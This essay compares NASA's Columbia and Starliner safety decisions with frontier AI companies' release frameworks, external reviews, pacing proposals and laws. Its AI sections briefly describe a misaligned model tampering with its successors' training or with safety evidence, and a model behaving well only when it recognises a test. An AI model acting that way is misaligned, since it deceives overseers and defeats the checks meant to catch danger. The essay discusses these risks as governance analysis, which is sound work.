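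Delaying STS-113 would have kept a crew on the space station beyond its 180-day limit and jeopardized NASA's target of launching a station module, Node 2, on 19 February 2004. Linda Ham attended the review and later chaired the mission management team for Columbia's flight. During that flight she reread the argument for flying STS-113 and called it "lousy".

### The damage analysis

The day after launch, analysts saw on film that something large had hit the left wing. They could not tell exactly where, because one tracking camera had lost track of the Shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the top of the wing. The location mattered because tiles covered the underside, while the front edge was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a composite that could withstand much greater heat.

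Boeing's engineers worked through a holiday weekend and estimated the foam's size and speed with remarkable accuracy. To predict the damage to the tiles, they used a model called Crater:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the hole, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density and V is its impact speed. V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. The foam's speed and density were within the model's tested range. But its 6-inch diameter was three times the upper limit, and its volume was about 400 times that of the largest test piece.

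Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the model had overestimated damage in the small tests and did not account for the tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. These were reasonable points, but nobody knew whether the model would still overestimate damage from debris this large. The engineer who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations.

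For the carbon panels, the team used a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have hit a panel at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam would not break through because it was less dense than ice. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a panel and made a hole about 16 inches across.

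Both calculations had therefore produced warnings, which the engineers had used their judgement to set aside. But they knew how uncertain they were and wanted pictures of the wing.

### Three requests for pictures

The US military had equipment that could photograph spacecraft in orbit. A NASA case study (2013) describes it as highly classified and far better than anything NASA had. The procedure for requesting it was long established but rarely used.

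Three people separately asked for pictures. Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, then a Shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, on the day the analysts found the strike. On 21 January, a contractor's manager phoned Lambert Austin, the head of Shuttle integration in Houston, about getting them. The same day, the engineers assessing the damage asked their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to seek pictures, and he emailed his engineering managers to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

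Hale and Austin contacted the military, which began to make plans. On the morning of 22 January, Ham called several managers to find out who had a "requirement" for pictures. None said they did, and she never asked the team analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. According to notes obtained by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Ham said that even if they saw something, they couldn't do anything about it. She also worried about losing time for experiments while Columbia turned to face the cameras.

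Later that morning, Ham emailed Austin and another manager to ask whether foam was too light to ever cause dangerous damage. Austin's reply that afternoon began "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. The managers understood the danger in general but did not reopen the request.

Rocha's team took the cancellation as a refusal. The team now had to prove that it needed pictures, but without them it could not show how bad the damage was. The board called this a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe. Robert Lund of Thiokol had described the night before Challenger's launch in the same way. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. On 24 January, the management team heard that the analysis showed no danger to the flight, but heard little about the uncertainty in that analysis.

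Ham's argument that nothing could be done was the most important one, because if it was true, the pictures had no value for the crew. Let p be the probability of fatal damage, d the probability that pictures would reveal it, and r the probability that NASA could then save the crew. The probability that taking pictures saves the crew is

p × d × r

If these are 1 percent, 50 percent and 20 percent (invented figures), the pictures have a one in 1,000 chance of saving seven people, and taking them means losing a few hours of experiments. If r is zero, the pictures are useless however likely the damage is.

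Nobody checked whether r was zero. After the accident, the board asked NASA to work out what it could have done. The crew could have stretched its supplies until about 15 February. Technicians were already preparing Atlantis for its next flight, and by working around the clock they might have had it ready for a rescue by about 10 February. A rescue would have required quick action and a lot of luck, but there was a real chance of one, which shrank each day managers waited.

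### Would any rule have forced an inspection?

The board describes no flight rule that would have required an inspection. NASA had inspected a Shuttle for this kind of damage on STS-27R in 1988, when mission control asked the crew of Atlantis to examine the tiles with a camera on the robot arm the day after launch. The commander said the orbiter looked as if someone had "blasted" it with a shotgun. One tile was missing, but it had covered a thick aluminium plate, which may have prevented a burn-through. NASA's managers chose to inspect the tiles on that flight, and nothing obliged their successors to do the same. Columbia had no robot arm on its last flight, and the crew could not see the damaged part of the wing from the windows, so an inspection would have required a spacewalk or the military's cameras.

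NASA had procedures that could have helped. Engineers first classed the strike as "out-of-family", meaning outside previous experience. Under the rules, the group studying it should have become a Tiger Team, with defined responsibilities and supervision by the programme's managers. It became a "Debris Assessment Team" instead, with no guidance except a deadline. The mission management team was supposed to meet every day but met five times in 16 days.

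A better rule could have been one line long: if film shows debris hitting the heat shield, get pictures of the area within two days. Analysts had the film on 17 January, so this rule would have prevented the argument about a "requirement". It would also have applied to Ham, who had good reason to hope that the foam was harmless because she was helping to manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if foam was a danger.

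### What NASA wrote afterwards

According to NASA's report, an agency team that studied the Columbia accident's lessons for all of NASA concluded that anomalies "should be considered problems until proven otherwise".

Putting this into practice was harder. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), seven members of the group that monitored NASA's progress, criticised the preparations for STS-114, the first flight after the accident. They wrote that when NASA could not finish a heat shield repair method in time, it simply decided that repair was no longer mandatory for that flight. They warned that turning mandatory items into "goals" "sends a strong message to everyone that nothing is mandatory". The tank project also listed its unmet certification requirements in a separate document to avoid needing waivers.

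STS-120 carried Node 2 into orbit in October 2007, more than three years late. This was the module whose launch date had put so much pressure on managers in 2002. By then NASA had detailed rules, and those for this flight scheduled inspections of the heat shield whether or not anyone had seen debris hit it. On the second day, the crew surveyed the nose, the front edges of the wings and the area around the cabin. On the third, the Shuttle turned over slowly near the station so that the astronauts there could photograph its underside.

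The mission management team then put the heat shield into one of four classes:

| Class | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No-go for deorbit | Analysis, tests and past flights cannot clear the damage | Reach the station, even with propellant meant for the return; repair the damage or wait for rescue |
| Damaged | The structure will probably lose significant strength, but not enough to make losing the crew likely | Return in an emergency; otherwise repair it first if that is no riskier than returning with the damage |
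| Degraded | Limited local damage, with a risk close to that of a normal return | Return as it is, or consider a repair |
| Acceptable | Reviewers have cleared the whole heat shield | Return without restrictions |

Under these rules, damage that nobody could clear was a "no-go", so uncertainty counted against returning. With such damage, the crew would shelter on the station even in an emergency that normally required an immediate landing.

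The rules also covered emergencies that arose before the inspection was complete. If an engine failed during launch, controllers were to assume that the heat shield was sound, because film of the launch would take about two hours to reach the analysts and the abort that put the least heat on the Shuttle had to begin within four minutes. In orbit, a serious failure normally meant returning without an inspection. But if several sources showed a severe strike, the rules advised inspecting anyway and accepting the risk of another failure in the meantime. That choice could not be settled in advance, so the rules described the dangers on each side and left the decision to engineering judgement.

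One part of the rules partly supports Ham. After the accident, engineers studied how to make re-entry gentler on a damaged Shuttle. Approved methods, such as removing weight, lowered temperatures on the front of the wing by only about 5 percent, and flying with the nose higher might give another 5 percent. These reductions could hardly have saved a wing with a hole in it, so the new rules relied on repair and rescue. Columbia also could not have reached the space station from its orbit. When NASA sent a Shuttle on a similar flight to repair the Hubble telescope in 2009, it kept another ready on a second launch pad.

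An inspection could also show that no repair was needed. In August 2007, Endeavour's crew found a deep gouge in its tiles. Engineers tested replicas of the damage on the ground, managers decided against a repair, and Endeavour landed safely.

### Starliner's known leak

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the space station under a contract that left much of the design to the company. Boeing had flown it twice without a crew before its first crewed flight. The capsule used helium to push propellant to its thrusters. Engineers found a helium leak after a faulty rocket valve stopped a launch attempt in May 2024. Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, told reporters that the craft could tolerate a leak a hundred times worse. NASA left the leak unrepaired and launched Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June.

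This decision was sensible if only one seal was faulty, but seven of the eight helium manifolds in the service module leaked during the mission, according to the findings of NASA's later investigation, reported in SpaceQ (2026). The probable cause was a seal material that reacted badly with the oxidiser, along with poorly fitting O-rings. The first leak was therefore a sign of a fault shared by the seals, the kind of fault that had worried the engineers who objected to the Shuttle's fuel sensor waiver in 2006. Before the launch, engineers had also discovered that the propulsion system did not meet NASA's requirement to tolerate two failures during the burn to leave orbit, a flaw that had been in the design since early development.

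NASA had earlier warnings about the thrusters too. Some had failed on both uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters could get hotter than their qualification limits. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that NASA accepted this risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". As with the Shuttle's foam, managers let a spacecraft fly again after it had survived a problem that nobody had explained.

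### Breaking a flight rule near the station

On 6 June, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the station. According to SpaceNews, the spacecraft's software switched off any thruster that seemed to respond slowly or produce too little thrust, so some of the five might still have been usable.

The flight rules normally required the crew to abandon the docking if one more failure could cost them full control. Jalopnik's *Astronauts Lost Control Of Boeing Starliner While Docking With International Space Station* reports that NASA waived the rules, and then more thrusters failed. Starliner could no longer move towards the station. Mission control remotely restarted four of the five failed thrusters, and the capsule docked.

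The investigators approved of this waiver because backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the crew in greater danger. Abandoning a docking is usually the cautious choice, but it also requires working thrusters. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the mission, said the controllers had "appropriately challenged" the rules.

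### The decision to send Starliner home empty

The crew had planned to stay for eight to 14 days, but engineers spent the summer trying to find out whether the thrusters would work on the way home. When engineers fired the thrusters in orbit, thrust was close to normal. But a thruster put through a similar series of firings on the ground lost thrust, as the ones in space had earlier, and a Teflon part in a valve had bulged out of place. Stich said this "upped the level of discomfort", The Space Review reported in August. The thrusters in orbit had recovered, but nobody could fully explain why or say how long the recovery would last.

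Boeing said publicly that it was confident Starliner could bring the crew home, but many NASA engineers were less sure. On 24 August, after a formal review, administrator Bill Nelson announced that Starliner would return without its crew. Nelson had flown on the last Shuttle mission before the Challenger accident, and he cited both Shuttle accidents when explaining why it was important to let people speak up.

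As heise online's *Starliner failure is among NASA's most serious incidents* recounts, SpaceX's next Dragon capsule flew to the station with two seats free for Wilmore and Williams. It brought them home in March 2025. This plan had risks too, because for about three weeks after Starliner left, an emergency evacuation would have put them in improvised places in the cargo area of another Dragon.

Starliner landed safely in September 2024, so its crew would probably have survived had they been aboard. But as with the Shuttle's waivers, one safe landing is weak evidence about the size of the risk. During the descent, a thruster failed in the crew module, a different part of the craft from the one engineers had debated all summer. If its only backup had also failed, a crew on board would have died. The thruster failure is stronger evidence for NASA's caution than the safe landing is against it,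 because it revealed dangers that the summer's calculations had left out.

### What the investigation found

In February 2026, NASA published its investigation of the Starliner flight and classed it as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. Although nobody was hurt, the loss of control near the station and the financial damage met the criteria.

The investigators interviewed 66 people and described a decision process that had worked badly. Some engineers felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe, instead of Boeing having to prove it safe, and one compared opposing the programme's view to "pushing a rock uphill". Others remembered yelling. The management team published no agenda, so people went to every meeting in case the decision about how to return the crew was made there. Nobody was sure how NASA's programmes and Boeing shared the authority to decide. NASA's outside safety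 panel thought that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made this much clearer.

The investigators traced these problems to three causes. NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely in the early years, Boeing had not properly checked how its thrusters would work within the whole spacecraft, and NASA's programme accepted too much risk because it was so keen to have two working suppliers. Launch preparations made this worse, as the team spent 41 of the 60 months before the flight within six months of a planned launch date.

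The investigation had still not fully explained the thruster failures. Isaacman said NASA would not put another crew on Starliner until it understood and corrected the causes and fully qualified the propulsion system (Central Florida Public Media, 2026). If NASA had required this after Starliner's second test flight in 2022, Wilmore and Williams would not have launched when they did.

### Why the two decisions went differently

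| | Columbia, 2003 | Starliner, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Film of the strike, models used outside their limits, no pictures of the wing | Flight data, firings in orbit and tests on the ground; cause still uncertain |
| Time | 16 days in orbit, with rescue less likely each day | Eleven weeks from docking to the decision |
| Alternatives | A difficult rescue or repair, which nobody examined | A working capsule from another company |
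| Dissent | Managers dropped the requests for pictures and heard little of the engineers' doubt | Angry, confused meetings, but the doubts reached the top and prevailed |

NASA had learned to listen to some extent by 2024, since a doubt as serious as Rocha's did not stay in an unsent email. But engineers on both missions felt that they had to prove the danger, and Starliner's meetings, as investigators described them, are not a good model to follow.

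The alternatives probably mattered more. With a Dragon available, r in the formula above was close to one, and managers could act on their doubts without first proving Starliner would fail. The station also gave them time to run tests. Columbia's managers had neither advantage. They assumed no rescue was possible, so they saw little reason to look for damage.

NASA could use a Dragon because it had paid two companies to build crew capsules. But the investigators attributed much of the risk that NASA accepted on Starliner to its desire for two suppliers.

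## What frontier AI companies commit to before a launch

Just as NASA has set conditions for Starliner's next crewed flight, companies that build frontier AI have published rules about when a model is ready. These safety frameworks tie capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) to the safeguards a model needs. Anthropic (maker of Claude) adopted one in September 2023, and OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) had followed by May 2024.

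An AI company makes several launch decisions about a model instead of one: whether to start a large training run, whether to let its own staff and software use the finished model, and whether to release it to customers. Internal use comes before release and has its own dangers. A model that does research inside the company could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe.

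### The three frameworks compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest of the three, but the company was still applying it in August 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
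| What the company assesses | Help with biological and chemical weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | Misuse, such as for weapons or cyberattacks; automated AI research and misalignment |
| Limit | Four thresholds, mostly in words | "High" and "Critical" levels for each ability | "Critical Capability Levels", with early-warning tests |
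| Response | Safeguards, security projects and published risk analysis | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Mitigations, and a written case for safety before release |
| Phase covered | Training, internal use and release, mainly through periodic reports | Release and some internal use; development at Critical | Release, and large-scale internal use at advanced research levels |
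| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Way around the limit | The board can change the policy, or approve going ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks | Adjustment if a rival releases without comparable safeguards | The company's own judgement |
| Outside check | Required only for some reports on the most capable models | When OpenAI thinks it is warranted | Where "required or appropriate" |

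The limits are much vaguer than NASA's. The Shuttle's nitrogen criterion gave two pressure ranges, the hours during which they applied and the reason for each number. A model crosses Anthropic's first threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic admits in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. So the company has to decide how to measure the danger at about the same time as it decides whether to proceed.

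Anthropic and OpenAI do use numerical thresholds for one danger, AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the normal rate. One of OpenAI's definitions of "Critical" is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These measure slightly different things, but Anthropic's threshold should be reached much earlier. OpenAI's planned response is stricter, however. Anthropic plans projects and reports, while under OpenAI's framework the company would halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

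Anthropic's main safety document, the Risk Report, is also not tied to a launch. The company publishes it every three to six months, after approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, learn of the decision afterwards. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only internally, the company has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so the model could be in use inside the company for weeks before outsiders learn of those risks.

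Critics have found gaps in the other two frameworks as well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework's attention to the internal use of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. But the critique says the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section of Google's framework "thin" and its external accountability limited.

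### From test results to a release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Its system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks, is dated 9 November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the card with the company's policy on automated research.

A model could meet that threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or through a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that is probably due to automation. According to the card, Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace those staff. Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November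 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Under NASA's lightning criteria, a launch team with an "uncertain" assessment would have had to hold the launch, but Anthropic could release Mythos 5.2 while uncertain whether it had crossed the research threshold. Even a firm finding that it had would not have required a hold, because in that case Anthropic's policy mostly calls for research, record-keeping and reporting.

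Anthropic had the same difficulty nine months earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model did not cross the research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a written case that the risks from misalignment were under control. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was a sensible way to handle a threshold that was hard to assess, since the company did part of the work that crossing it would have required.

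Anthropic said in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

OpenAI treated an uncertain result more strictly in August 2026, at least in how it classified the danger. After a few days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, the company decided that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI counted the doubt against the model, just as missing data counts against a launch under the lightning criteria. It has since released models named Astra to the public, which under the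 framework required its leadership to judge that the safeguards were sufficient.

### How the limits have moved

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

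These conditions would meet some of the tests for a sound waiver, since they require new evidence and a public explanation, but the adjustment has no expiry date. The clause also makes OpenAI's limit depend on what its least careful competitor does. A rival's reckless release does not make OpenAI's model safer, though the model may add less risk if anyone who wants to do harm can already use the rival's.

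Anthropic's original policy came closer to a launch commit criterion. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

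Anthropic had loosened some details of its policy by then. A review of the policy's first year found that the company had finished one set of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and, in one area, not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold safety margin. In October 2024 it doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, explaining that frequent tests had left less time for better ones and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin confidently. In May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the potential thieves its next security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

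Anthropic published plausible technical reasons for these changes. But NASA's experience with waivers is a reason for caution when an organisation relaxes a requirement shortly after missing it or shortly before having to meet it.

The February 2026 rewrite was much larger. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own. It argues that the danger depends on every developer. If the careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

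RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong, put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake, because it lowers the chance to 60 percent. But every company that trusts itself more than its rivals will reach the same conclusion, and most of them must be wrong about being the safest. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 percent (an invented figure), racing leaves them all worse off.

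Two commitments in Anthropic's policy are meant to help with this problem. If the company has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, when pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

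In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers have a point about reliability, since a promise does little to constrain a company that drops it when competition makes it hard to keep. Anthropic's best defence is that it changed the promise openly and before it was due. But it did so mainly because of its competitors, whereas NASA's soundest changes to its limits were based on new evidence about the danger.

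Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". In 2005, members of NASA's return-to-flight group criticised a similar shift from requirements to "goals".

### METR's review of October 2026

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely that severe misalignment runs through a whole model. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several narrower kinds of misalignment.

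METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

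A "low risk" verdict based on a model's limited ability can go out of date with the next model, whereas one based on good safeguards or sound alignment would still partly hold if models became more capable.

METR also lacked confidence that the assessment would detect a higher risk if there was one. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could mislead everyone who relies on the results, causing the shared mistake represented in the earlier formulas for polls.

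METR, an outside reviewer, was given access to examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A launch poll mostly lacks this kind of double-checking.

### A threshold met, and what followed

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research concerns the overall rate of AI progress. If normal progress multiplies a measure of capability by g in one year, progress at a times the normal rate multiplies it by

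gᵃ

In the policy's example, normal progress combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold improvement in efficiency, so g is 9. Doubling the rate gives 9², or 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because research output does not always grow in proportion to input.

Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes cases where progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI, but other obstacles keep the overall pace steady or slowing. Anthropic said that it wanted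 to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and that this had proved hard to define.

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. With a g of 9, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81, a difference probably smaller than the error in the estimate. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it at that time.

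Anthropic recorded the change in its filings with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, a day after the date on the Mythos 5.2 card, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

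The two documents are compatible, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's direction. Acting on a forecast also makes sense here, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof will notice the acceleration late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and METR reported that Anthropic's redactions had kept it from sharing the forecasts for future models.

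The policy then calls for several kinds of work:

- ambitious research on security against the best-funded attackers
- complete logs of critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats from people or models
- systematic tests of Claude's alignment, including study of its internal workings
- in-house attempts to break the safeguards that work better than the efforts of everyone in the company's established bug bounty programmes
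- published reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, ahead of a January 2027 target, the company completed an automated system for attacking its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. After the determination, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

Nothing on the list requires Anthropic to stop training or hold back a release. It is also unclear whether the stricter commitments for "highly capable" models apply. The policy uses that label for a model that crosses the research threshold, and Anthropic has said that the capabilities it expected crossed the threshold but its newest model did not. Anthropic had to work out what to do once the condition was met, whereas a flight rule specifies the controllers' response in advance.

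### The pacing proposals of November 2026

Twenty days later, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy had not required. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 30 November by the company's chief executive, proposed principles for a law on frontier AI and described voluntary first steps. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects including alignment.

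The second step is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants a law to set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency increase it.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of delays using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay and the later training run can use better methods. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about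 four weeks.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. This result and Lifland's come from the same group's forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other. Still, both delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

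If the extra six weeks produce a better-aligned model or prevent a theft, the pretraining delay could be worthwhile even if capabilities arrive almost on schedule, so days of postponement are not the best measure of it. But the delay lacks a test for ending it, like the Shuttle's formula for cold weather. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage on the delay, in which he refers to "a higher standard of alignment and security" without saying how anyone would know that the company had reached it. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have been between training runs anyway.

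The 14-day wait is easier to check because it has a starting event and a fixed length. Its weakness is that it ends on schedule whatever the company learns. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. After earlier temporary changes of pace, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions.

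On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, developers would agree on the limits and need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

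A limit of this kind needs a measurement. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. (Models work with fragments of words.) Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gave every correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8.

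Perplexity would work as a redline in some ways. It is a single number, developers can measure it throughout pretraining, and it usually falls as models grow, so developers could stop a training run when perplexity reached an agreed value. But two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That training can make a model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it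 better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Similarly, the Shuttle's air temperature criterion did not capture the danger to Challenger's booster joints.

### What the law requires before a release

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

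Most large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which they follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they define in advance. This promise is the nearest thing in current regulation to a launch commit criterion, but the company sets the limit and decides whether the model meets it. Signatories normally send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it.

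The most important duties in the United States come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or require the state's approval for a launch. New York's RAISE Act is due to add similar duties in January 2027.

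Companies sometimes make their most ambitious promises outside the documents that satisfy these laws. Anthropic's policy leaves California's definitions of catastrophic risk to separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them. A company therefore doesn't necessarily break the law when it drops a voluntary promise that was never in its compliance document.

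Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by the end of November 2026. Parekh (2026) writes in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that the federal government nevertheless took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block training, internal use and releases that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". It would also require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the proposal's provisions that states could set stricter rules in most areas and that companies complying with the law could still be sued for harm caused by their carelessness.

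## Whether launch commit criteria could work for frontier AI

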